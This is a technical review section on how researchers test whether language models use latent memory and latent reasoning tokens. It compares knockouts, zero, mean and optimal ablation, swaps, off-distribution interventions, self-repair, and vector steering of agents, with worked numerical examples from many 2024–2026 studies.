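Cheng and colleagues warn that the knockout creates a "training-inference inconsistency" because the model never trained without the module. Removing it may therefore add noise, especially on tasks that mix several abilities. For this reason, they focus on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, the most and least sensitive groups of benchmarks. This is a reasonable way to find a clear signal, but the division is probably less clear on the benchmarks in between.

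In normal use, the gate sometimes falls close to zero because the fetched vectors don't fit the context. The later layers therefore normally receive inputs where the module contributes almost nothing at one position, but not inputs where it contributes nothing at every position.

Another of their results suggests how the model could come to depend on Engram. They compared its hidden states with those of a model without the module and found that layer 5 with Engram most resembled roughly layer 12 without it. Their explanation is that an ordinary model uses its early layers to assemble a name like "Diana, Princess of Wales" from separate tokens, while Engram supplies the assembled name by lookup. If so, the model with Engram may never have learned to assemble names well. With Engram switched off, it could fail a question about Diana even if its other layers store the relevant fact, because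 those layers no longer receive a usable representation of who the question is about.

### Comparing the knockout with a model trained without memory

In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small models on about 40,000 invented facts, each linking one entity to another through a relation. The main model passes its input through the same three layers four times and reads from a shared memory after each of the first three passes. The memory has 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses two of them for each reading. Niu also trained the same looped layers without the memory.

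With its memory, the model recalled 99.8% of 4,000 test facts. With the memory's output set to zero, it recalled 33%, averaged over five training runs. The model trained without a memory also recalled 99.8%.

The same comparison is possible for Engram because Cheng and colleagues also trained a 27B model that puts Engram's share of the parameters into additional experts. The table's knockout scores for Engram are the percentages above multiplied by the 27B Engram model's normal scores.

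| Model and test | With the module | Module switched off | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped model, recall of facts (%) | 99.8 | 33 | 99.8 |
| Engram, TriviaQA | 50.7 | about 15 | 48.8 |
| Engram, C3 | 63.6 | about 59 | 60.1 |

The last column shows that the looped model's other layers can hold nearly all the facts if they train without a memory, although the knockout alone might suggest that they cannot. The difference between the first and last columns shows that the module adds nothing to the finished looped model's performance and 1.9 points to Engram's on TriviaQA. The difference between the last two columns, about 67 points for the looped model and 34 for Engram, reflects how much the rest of each model has come to depend on the module. Deleting MemGen's latent sequences avoids this problem because its frozen reasoner could not develop such a dependence.

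Niu interprets the result as offloading, meaning that training put the facts in the memory because it was available, so the looped layers never had to learn them. But the looped layers might contain many of the facts and fail to produce them without their usual input. One could test this by switching the memory off, briefly training the remaining layers on half of the facts, and then testing the other half. If recall of the untrained half rises well above 33%, the layers already contained those facts. If it stays near 33%, the facts were probably in the memory.

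Niu's other interventions on the same memory give very different numbers.

| Intervention | Share of facts recalled |
|---|---|
| None | 0.998 |
| Set the memory's whole output to zero | 0.33 |
| Suppress only the expert that a fact mainly uses, at every pass | 0.169 |
| Set all the experts to zero | 0.020 |
| Set the router to zero | 0.013 |

Suppressing one expert did more harm than removing the whole memory, although the two tests may not have used exactly the same facts. A likely reason is that the router then selects other experts, which supply vectors for other facts, and the model might perform better with no memory than with a wrong one. Wrong memories would also explain the router result. The router has only about 0.15% as many parameters as the memory store, and the experts still contained everything they had learned, but the model could no longer select the right ones.

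The result for zeroing all the experts is harder to explain. The memory's output is a weighted mixture of the experts' outputs, so if every expert outputs zero, the memory should add zero too, as it does in the 0.33 test. Niu cautions against equating the two results but doesn't explain why they differ. Anyone quoting a single figure for how much the model depends on its memory should say which of these operations produced it.

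As a control, Niu suppressed experts other than the main ones used to recall the fact, and recall stayed at 0.988 or higher. But the router selects only two of the 128 experts, so most of the suppressed ones were probably inactive, like many of the control features in Mao and colleagues' transplants.

Niu also deleted random fractions of the experts' parameters and tested the model on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The model had not seen these combinations in training.

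| Expert parameters deleted | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| 25% | 0.997 | 0.524 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 0.020 |

If two-hop accuracy fell only because facts were lost independently of one another, it would be about 0.807 × 0.997² = 0.80 after the 25% deletion and 0.807 × 0.791² = 0.50 after the 50% deletion. The real scores are much lower. Deleting random parameters probably makes every retrieved vector slightly wrong. Such a vector may be accurate enough to answer a direct question but not for the model to use in its next pass. In a test with only two-hop questions, this would look like a loss of stored facts.

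### Disabling only what an edit added

A knockout is easier to interpret when the model has a known earlier state to return to. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *EngramEdit* by changing 2,000 facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a language model that also looks up vectors for short token sequences. They altered only those vectors, updating 9,253 in total. An edit might replace a person's employer, for example.

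Cai and colleagues then tested 2,000 prompts used for editing and 4,000 rewordings. In 5,850 of the 6,000 cases, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one. For each case, they disabled the updates connected with the edited fact (4.7 on average) and left the original vectors in place. The preference reversed in 5,228 cases. Disabling all 9,253 updates had almost the same effect.

The 622 cases that survived are about the number expected with no edit. Before editing, the model already preferred the "new" answer for 9.5% of the editing prompts and 11.2% of the rewordings, or about 638 cases. Disabling a handful of updates thus seems to have returned the model to its earlier behaviour. That makes general damage an unlikely explanation, since the replacement values are the ones the model originally trained with.

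The random control is weaker evidence than it appears. Cai and colleagues disabled the same number of updates belonging to other facts, matched for token sequence length, and none of the 5,850 cases failed. They note that the control doesn't match the size of the updates or how common the sequences are. A bigger problem is that an update affects the model only if its token sequence appears in the input, and a sequence chosen from another fact will usually be absent. Disabling these updates shifted the model's preference by an average of only 0.0003, which suggests that most of them were inactive. A stricter control would disable updates that belong to other facts but are active on the same prompt.

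### How the replacement value can change the verdict

Cheng and colleagues replaced Engram's output with zeros. This is the same as deleting the output because it is a term in a sum, but the equivalence doesn't hold for memory stored as tokens or cache entries. Instead of zeros, researchers can use the output's mean or its value from a randomly chosen input, which is called resampling.

Three toy models show how much this choice can matter. Each answers yes if its score is positive and no if it is negative. The question supplies evidence x, which is positive when the right answer is yes and negative when it is no. The memory supplies m. The right answer is yes for half of the questions, and all three models are normally 100% accurate. The last four columns give the accuracy, in percent, after replacing m.

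| Score | Normal values of m | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + m − 10, with x = ±3 | 9 or 11, regardless of x | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| x · m², with x = ±1 | 1 or −1, regardless of x | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| x + m, with x = ±1 | 2 when x = 1, −2 when x = −1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

In the model with the score x + m − 10, the memory m is always near 10, so the −10 roughly cancels it. Zeroing the memory leaves the −10 in place, and the model answers no to everything. In the model with x · m², the mean memory is 0, so zeroing the memory and replacing it with the mean both make every score 0, and the model's answers are no better than guesses. In the model with x + m, resampling brings in a memory that contradicts the question half of the time, and the memory outweighs the question.

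None of the three models needs the memory's information, since x always gives the right answer. But a researcher who only zeroed the memory would conclude that two of them depend on that information, and one who only resampled the memory would conclude that only the third does.

Zeroing tends to disrupt a model more than the other standard ways of switching off a module. The 2024 paper *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* compared zeroing with mean replacement when cutting a model down to the parts needed for one task. The reduced model had to keep more parts to perform well with zeroing than with mean replacement. The paper's suggested explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant part can give later, relevant parts inputs outside their usual distribution.

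Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt. It removes information about the current input, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E_x [ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, M_A(x, a) is its output when component A has the value a, and L measures how much the two outputs differ. The search starts from the component's average value and improves it by gradient descent.

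Let g(a) be the average damage from using the constant a as the replacement, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than a*. Zeroing and mean replacement each give g(a) for one particular a, and resampling gives an average of g(a) over many values of a, so none of them can fall below the minimum of g. If zeroing does more damage than a*, the excess must be spoofing, because neither replacement contains any information about the input.

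Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean replacement. So for a typical component in this test, almost nine tenths of the apparent effect of zeroing came from inserting zeros rather than from losing the component's information.

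Like mean replacement, optimal ablation can leave in place whatever information all inputs share. Researchers fit the replacement constant to data, so they need separate data to measure its effect. The constant may also lie outside the component's normal range. In the toy model with x · m², for example, even setting m to 100 gives perfect accuracy. An effect of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the component. In the model with x + m, the best constant leaves accuracy at 100%, but a wrong memory still changes the answer.

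The same replacement can also be mild for one input and extreme for another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale using pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false. If a unit's two normal values have midpoint c, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one, then replacing the unit's value with v gives a dose of

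λ = 2(c − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 inserts the partner's value.

Suppose a unit has the value 12 on a true statement and 8 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 10. Zeroing the unit on the true statement gives a dose of 2(10 − 0)/(−4) = −5, which moves it five times as far past the midpoint as inserting the partner's value would. On the false statement the dose is +5, so zeroing strengthens the existing signal. If the two values were 10.5 and 9.5, the doses would be −20 and +20, so zeroing would not leave the unit neutral in that case either.

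### Combinations that never occur naturally

Replacement values taken from real runs can still produce an unrealistic state, because each value may be normal while the combination is not. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural states lie within a distance r of some centre, and the states (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from that centre, are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the natural region.

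Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods produce hidden states that differ measurably from natural ones. The methods were adding the average difference between two groups, rebuilding a hidden state from sparse features, and swapping a learned part of the hidden state.

Such a difference may be harmless. If the next layer ignores the direction in which the state has moved, its output stays the same. The danger is that the altered state activates a part of the network that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. It reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

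u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The experimenter subtracts the average B vector from the average A vector to get (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). They then add this difference to a B vector to see whether the answer changes.

| Input | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
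| Natural A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Average of the two natural A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The answer changes from B to A, as the experimenter hoped, but it does so because of u₃, which is inactive for all four natural inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises A. The last row shows that averages can also be unnatural, because the average of the two A vectors gets the answer B. A mean memory vector may likewise fail to do what any of the individual memories did.

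A disturbance can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third possible answer, C, and an input that represents context. The altered vector still gives A in most contexts, but it gives C when the context value is between 0.75 and 1, where a natural vector would not. This is a particular concern for agents because their context changes at every step, so a replacement that seems harmless at one step could cause an error several steps later.

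As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained the swapping method with a penalty for moving away from natural states. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. They caution that closer states can still activate otherwise unused parts of a network, and recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the hidden states and repeat it in several contexts. For a memory module, researchers could compare the later layers' hidden states after a knockout with the range seen in ordinary runs.

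### When other parts compensate

Off-distribution states can make a memory look more important than it is, while compensation can make it look less important. Suppose an agent has two latent copies of a password and reads each correctly with probability 0.9, independently. It needs only one correct reading to log in.

| Copies removed | Success rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | – |
| A only | 0.90 | −0.09 |
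| B only | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| Both | 0 | −0.99 |

Together, the copies account for all of the success rate, although removing only one at a time suggests that each is almost useless and that together they account for just 0.18 of it.

GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model normally scores the correct name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

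Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect in 2023, after finding that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for one another. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to the rescaling of hidden states. For example, two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, add up to a vector of length 5. When the model rescales this vector to length 1, the contributions shrink to 0.6 and 0.8. If an experimenter removes the shorter contribution, the other has length 1 after rescaling instead of 0.8, so it is a quarter stronger even though no other component has responded to the removal.

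Rushing and Nanda also found late neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is missing. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it does have a common explanation. In their view, the compensating units are counterweights that already oppose the main signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes the opposition. They describe a unit's contribution to the answer as a straight line,

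E(λ) = b + γλ

where λ is the dose applied to the main signal, b is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on that signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. With b = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 in the normal model (λ = 1), +1 when the signal is neutral (λ = 0) and +4 when it is reversed (λ = −1). An experimenter who looked only before and after ablation might think that the unit had switched on to help.

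They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 81 units that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at other doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. They selected units whose outputs were linked to words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common among other units. Most of the evidence also comes from one task, measured at a single token.

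Counterweights affect how to interpret an ablation score. Suppose a memory adds 10 points to the right answer's score and a counterweight subtracts 3 in response. Removing the memory also removes the 3-point subtraction, so the score falls by 7. The memory's direct contribution is 10 points, but an ordinary ablation measures only its total effect, which is 7.

Gong and colleagues instead describe backups as dormant parts that become important only after a loss. They prove that any method that examines each part separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. But Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name task were counterweights already active before any loss. Gong and colleagues' score can't settle the disagreement because it measures the size of a head's effect, but not whether the head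 helps or opposes the right answer.

Their method for finding backups works under either explanation. It measures how much a part's effect grows once the main parts are gone:

growth of u = effect of removing u after the main parts are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

In the password example, removing copy B lowers success by 0.09 when copy A is present and by 0.90 when it is absent, so the effect grows by 0.81. Removing an irrelevant vector would have no effect in either case. In GPT-2 small, scoring heads by this growth ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead started by removing three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure averaged 40%. The score therefore seems to identify backups for these particular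 name movers, not heads that matter more after any disturbance.

They also removed the name movers while holding the heads identified by this score at their outputs from the intact model. This prevented the heads from compensating, and the margin fell sharply. This technique is harder to apply to an agent. Once the removal leads the agent to write a different word or take a different action, the outputs recorded from the intact run belong to a different text, and restoring them would put the model into yet another unnatural state.

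## Replacing, swapping and adding the content of latent tokens

Deleting a latent token removes both the information in its vector and the slot it occupied. The slot can help even if its content never varies, because it gives the model an extra position at which to compute before the next word. The model may also have learned to treat a block of latent tokens as a signal, such as a signal to answer briefly. To separate these benefits from that of the stored information, researchers keep the slots and change their content.

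Experimenters mostly replace a latent token's content with zeros, random noise, a fixed vector such as an average, or the vector from another input (the donor). As with the knockouts of whole modules, a drop in accuracy after inserting zeros or noise may only reflect the disturbance. If accuracy holds up, the task didn't require the original content. A donor's vector is more realistic but can mislead the model, so experimenters also check whether the model's answers move toward the donor's. In the hub transplants by Mao and colleagues, for example, answers changed but never switched to the donor's.

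These replacements usually change only the vector that enters the first layer. The position still attends to the prompt, so later layers can add new information there that subsequent tokens can attend to. The tests therefore cover only the input vector's contribution, not everything the model computes at that position.

### How much a memory about something else can help

*Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG, which compresses a passage into one vector that a language model reads along with a question. xRAG is a memory module, not an agent. The paper measured performance on TriviaQA by F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and an accepted answer.

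| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| No passage | 19.38 |
| The vector of another question's passage | 24.78 |
| The vector of the right passage | 29.88 |

An unrelated passage produced about half of the F1 gain over no passage (5.40 of 10.50 points), possibly because the vector prompted shorter answers and F1 penalises extra words. The unrelated passage's effect on how often the output contained an accepted answer was statistically uncertain.

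In another experiment, on questions about scientific papers, they trained the module that supplies the vector on the same constant input for every paper. It could learn a generally helpful vector but couldn't pass on any facts. Zeroing this vector still lowered F1 by 5.73 points. A module trained on the real papers scored higher, so content helped as well. The language model was frozen in both cases, so zeroing either module leaves the same model with the same score, S_zero. Therefore

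S_papers − S_zero = (S_papers − S_constant) + (S_constant − S_zero)

An ordinary ablation measures the left side, which includes the benefit of a vector that contains no information about the paper. Only the difference S_papers − S_constant depends on the paper's content.

Most other tests of this kind concern latent reasoning tokens, which a model computes in place of written intermediate steps, so applying their results to agent memory is an inference. A reasoning token contains what the model has just worked out from the prompt, while a memory can bring in information from elsewhere. The model can therefore do without the content of a reasoning token more easily than the content of a memory.

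### Swapping latent reasoning in COCONUT

COCONUT trains a model to feed its last hidden state back in as the next input several times before it answers in words. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, with five of these latent tokens per question. They then randomly swapped the latent tokens between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and did the same with written reasoning for comparison. The table gives accuracy before and after the swap and the share of answers that changed, all in percent.

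| Model | Latent tokens swapped | Answers changed | Written reasoning swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9 | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8 | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4 | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1 | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9 |

(LLaMA 2's 75.2 is identical to Qwen's score and almost twice its own score with latent tokens, so it may be a copying error.)

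Swapping latent tokens lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points, while swapping written reasoning lowered it by at least 19. The content of the latent tokens still affected which answers LLaMA 3 gave, but it did not make them better on average. Swapping the tokens changed 17.9% of the model's answers, and the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

The comparison with written reasoning exaggerates the contrast. Reasoning copied from another question often supports a particular option, and a model that follows it will be right about a quarter of the time, which is roughly the accuracy of LLaMA 2 and Falcon. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both how strongly written reasoning can mislead a model and how much the right reasoning helps.

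The choice of tasks also made an effect less likely. The models learned to use latent tokens on logic problems, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which five extra steps may not improve. A run without latent tokens would show whether they helped on MMLU.

### Latent tokens in models that reason about images

Before answering a question about a picture, latent visual reasoning models generate a block of latent tokens that are meant to work like a mental image, such as a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. Two studies from 2026 tested whether the models use the content of these tokens.

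In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) examined four methods (LVR, LanteRn, Monet and ILVR). They replaced the latent tokens with zeros, noise, or vectors made from part of an unrelated image, or skipped the tokens altogether. On two benchmarks, every model had at least one change that kept its accuracy within two percentage points of the original. Picking the mildest of the four changes slightly understates the loss, but no model did significantly better with its own tokens than under all the changes.

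On a third benchmark, VisCoT, replacing the latent tokens with zeros cut the score of one version of Monet from 76% to 41%, while skipping the tokens gave 78%. Testing only zeros would therefore have been misleading.

Viveiros and colleagues suspected that the models ignore the tokens because training doesn't encourage their use. The target for the tokens is usually a crop of the original picture, which is already in the model's input. To test this, they trained LanteRn on three kinds of data and gave it correct latent tokens, computed from the intermediate image. For comparison, they trained other copies with placeholder tokens that carried no information about that image. The table shows accuracy in percent.

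| Training and test data | Correct latent tokens | Uninformative replacements | Trained with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 79 | 78–80 | 79 |
| Pictures with the relevant region masked | 75 | 59–61 | 59 |
| Rotation puzzles with Tetris-like shapes | 86 | 25–30 | 34 |

In the puzzles, the model sees a shape before and after a rotation and has to apply the same rotation to another shape. The latent tokens show the rotation, which the model can't easily work out from the picture, and replacing them lowered accuracy to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The same method thus produced either a model that ignores its latent tokens or one that relies on them, depending on whether the tokens added information missing from the input.

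The model could read good latent tokens but had trouble producing them. Its accuracy was only 33% when it had to generate its own tokens for the puzzles. The tokens it generated for different puzzles were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Swapping them between puzzles would therefore change little, even though this model clearly responds to the content of latent tokens. So a swap may have no effect either because the model ignores the content or because the swapped tokens have almost the same content.

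In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the latent slots from the boundary markers, the two special tokens that open and close each block. They tested versions of Monet and ILVR along with their own method, MVH, designed to make the slots hold as much visual information as possible. Replacing the slots' content with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 0.027 across the six models.

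They also tested whether the latent tokens could replace the picture. One version of MVH scored 0.845 with the picture and 0.228 with a blank one. When it received the blank picture and the latent tokens it had produced from the real one, it scored 0.276, recovering only 7.8% of the difference. Few examples were usable for this test, so the estimate is rough.

When Guo and colleagues moved latent tokens from one example to another, the model gave the donor example's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but a model that ignored the swap would also rarely give the donor's answer. If it is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, it will pick any particular wrong option 10% of the time. The results are close to that figure, so they show no clear transfer, though they can't rule out a small effect.

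The boundary markers mattered much more in some models. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy by 0.585 in one version of MVH and by 0.651 in one version of ILVR, and both models got stuck producing one latent block after another. Monet and a later version of ILVR lost at most 0.02. Zeroing a control token presumably caused part of the large drops simply by disturbing the model, so another test is more informative. Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and wrongly without them, then kept the markers but removed the slots. In most MVH and ILVR settings, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly. Some were probably borderline questions that the model could have answered correctly after any small change to the input, so a different, harmless change to the input would be a useful control.

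Guo and colleagues found evidence against the idea that the slots store visual information for later use, but they note that the slots may still provide computation, timing or formatting.

### Studies that find causal structure

Other studies from 2026 conclude that latent reasoning steps do affect the answer. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied COCONUT and CODI. CODI trains latent steps to match the hidden states of a model that reasons in words. They used three base models, from GPT-2 to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, with six latent steps each. They set one step to zero, let the model recompute the later steps, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, models mostly changed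 less than 10%.

The effect varied from step to step. For one model, Li and colleagues repeated the test with six replacements, including averages and added noise, and found similar patterns across the steps. They also measured how changing one step altered the probabilities of the right answer's tokens when they read the answer out at each later step. In models that reason in words, each step mainly influenced the next one. Latent steps often had their main effect beyond the next step, and in COCONUT the early steps often influenced the last step directly.

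In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small separately on graph-hopping, which requires following links from one item to another, and on GSM8K arithmetic. They compared COCONUT and CODI with a "pause" model, which has the same number of extra positions but fills them with learned placeholder tokens instead of its own hidden states. The table shows accuracy with the latent steps and after removing them at test time.

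| Model | Graph-hopping | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| COCONUT with a mixed training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

COCONUT loses almost no accuracy on graph-hopping but more than three quarters of it on arithmetic. The model with a mixed training order does better on arithmetic without its latent steps. This may be because mixing the training stages exposed it to written reasoning throughout, so it can write out the steps when the latent ones are missing. Its score of 39.1 is close to the 41.9 of a GPT-2 trained to reason in words.

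Removal takes away slots and content together, but Aswal and colleagues also ran a test that keeps the slots. They recorded a clean run, started a second run from a problem with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the clean run into the second one. They scored the copied states with

IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_corrupted

where each KL term measures how far a run's output probabilities are from those of the clean run. A score of 1 means that the copied states fully restore the clean output, and 0 means that they don't help. On graph-hopping, copying the latent steps restored nothing. On arithmetic, copying all of them together gave the strongest recovery in both versions of COCONUT and in CODI, although the prompt still described the other problem. In these models the content of the latent steps clearly affects the answer.

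Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that latent steps carry reusable reasoning, but their numerical results are mixed.

| Intervention | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7 |
| Keep only the first step | 8.7 |
| Rotate an early step toward the answer | 21.5 |
| Move an early step along the gradient that favours the right answer | 24.1 |
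| Replace all latent steps with another problem's | 2.5 |
| Replace written reasoning with another problem's | 95.0 |

Deleting the latent steps changed about four times as many answers as replacing them with steps from another problem. Since the replacement keeps the slots filled, most of the effect of deletion seems to come from losing the slots rather than information about the problem. The two targeted edits show that later computation uses the vectors. But the experimenters used the right answer to choose the edits, so they put in information that the unedited vectors may not have contained.

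Chang and colleagues interpret the replacement as a transfer of plans because the latent steps pushed the model toward the donor's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If each case counts as a push either toward or away from the donor's answer, a replacement with no effect would score about 50%. Given this baseline and the 2.5% of answers that changed, the result looks more like weak dependence on content than a transferred plan.

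### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Aswal and colleagues applied the same removal to the same kinds of model and got opposite results on graph-hopping and arithmetic. Li and colleagues found larger effects on arithmetic than on everyday knowledge, and Viveiros and colleagues made a model depend on its latent tokens by changing only the data. In each case, the content of the latent tokens mattered more when it was harder for the model to get the answer directly from its input.

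In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), a language model receives 32 latent tokens from a chess engine, which evaluates positions far better than the language model. The researchers retrained the system with some of the 32 tokens replaced by tokens from other data points. The more tokens they replaced, the worse the system performed, until its performance approached that of a version that received only the engine's written output. The number of tokens never changed, so the extra slots can't explain the benefit of the latent tokens. Because the system was retrained, the experiment shows that it can learn something useful from the tokens' content, but not how an already trained system would react to a wrong token.

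The studies also measure different things, with the COCONUT study emphasising that accuracy stayed level and Li and colleagues that answers changed. Both can be true of the same model. The COCONUT swaps on MMLU changed 7.8% to 23.1% of answers, which overlaps with the rates that Li and colleagues take as evidence of causal structure.

Model size probably also contributes. Li and colleagues found that stronger base models changed fewer answers, and the MMLU swaps used larger models than most of the arithmetic studies. Those swaps also used a different task, so these experiments can't separate the effect of model size from that of the task. Training the same 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on arithmetic and running the swap on GSM8K would separate them.

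These results suggest that the content of an agent's latent memory should matter most when the agent can't find the same information in its prompt, its search results or its own earlier text. This prediction has to be tested on agents.

### Noise in NextMem's vectors

NextMem's decoder rebuilds a passage from 15 latent vectors alone. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to these vectors. Performance was stable up to a standard deviation of 0.8, and the vectors still contained useful information with stronger noise.

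Adding noise to a vector, unlike replacing the vector with noise, leaves the original content in place, and the decoder can recover it if each piece of information is spread over many coordinates. A model can therefore be robust to added noise and still depend completely on the content. The figure of 0.8 is also hard to interpret without the typical size of a coordinate. This noise is a tenth of that size if coordinates are usually around 8, but exceeds it if they are around 0.5.

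Two other changes to the vectors in the same study are easier to interpret. To save space, Zhang and colleagues divided each coordinate by the largest value it takes among the 15 vectors, rounded the result to one of 16 levels, and multiplied by the same value when reading the memory. Rounding lowered the overlap between the rebuilt and original passages only from 0.892 to 0.886 on SQuAD. When they left out the scaling on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset, the overlap fell from 0.855 to 0.031. The decoder thus still works despite small errors in every coordinate but fails when the coordinates lose their relative sizes.

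This makes NextMem's content essential for reconstruction, though not necessarily for an agent's decisions.

### Adding past experience to an agent

All of these experiments take away or replace content that a model already has. To test whether a memory is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers can instead add its content to an agent that lacks it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, did this with agents that had no written memory. Their method, NPM, turns past runs into a vector and adds it to the hidden states while the agent works, without changing the weights:

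1. The agent attempts each training task 16 times, and the researchers save hidden states from its runs.
2. They pair good behaviour with bad. Some pairs contrast successful and failed runs of the same task. Others contrast useful steps in a failed run with steps that repeated an action or broke the environment's rules.
3. For a new task, a search program finds the eight most similar past tasks. The main direction in which their good and bad hidden states differ becomes the vector v.
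4. At every token, the system replaces the hidden state h with h + αv in three middle-to-late layers. It chooses the largest strength α that keeps the next-token probabilities within a set distance of the originals.

NPM adds no tokens, so extra tokens can't account for its effect. Zhao and colleagues tested three models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld) and moving objects around a grid (BabyAI). The table gives average scores across the four. CAA and Mass-Mean are older methods that add one fixed vector, computed from the whole dataset. Workflows gives the agent written step-by-step instructions drawn from past runs.

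| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.60 | 28.14 | 30.63 |
| CAA (fixed vector) | 18.58 | 16.84 | 22.79 |
| Mass-Mean (fixed vector) | 24.71 | 26.04 | 31.89 |
| NPM | 28.87 | 31.39 | 36.32 |
| Workflows (text) | 32.68 | 34.23 | 37.90 |
| NPM and Workflows | 34.47 | 37.60 | 41.89 |

NPM raised the average by 3.25 to 6.27 points. It did slightly worse than written workflows, but combining the two gave the best average for every model. Vectors from past runs can therefore improve an agent that has no written memory of those runs.

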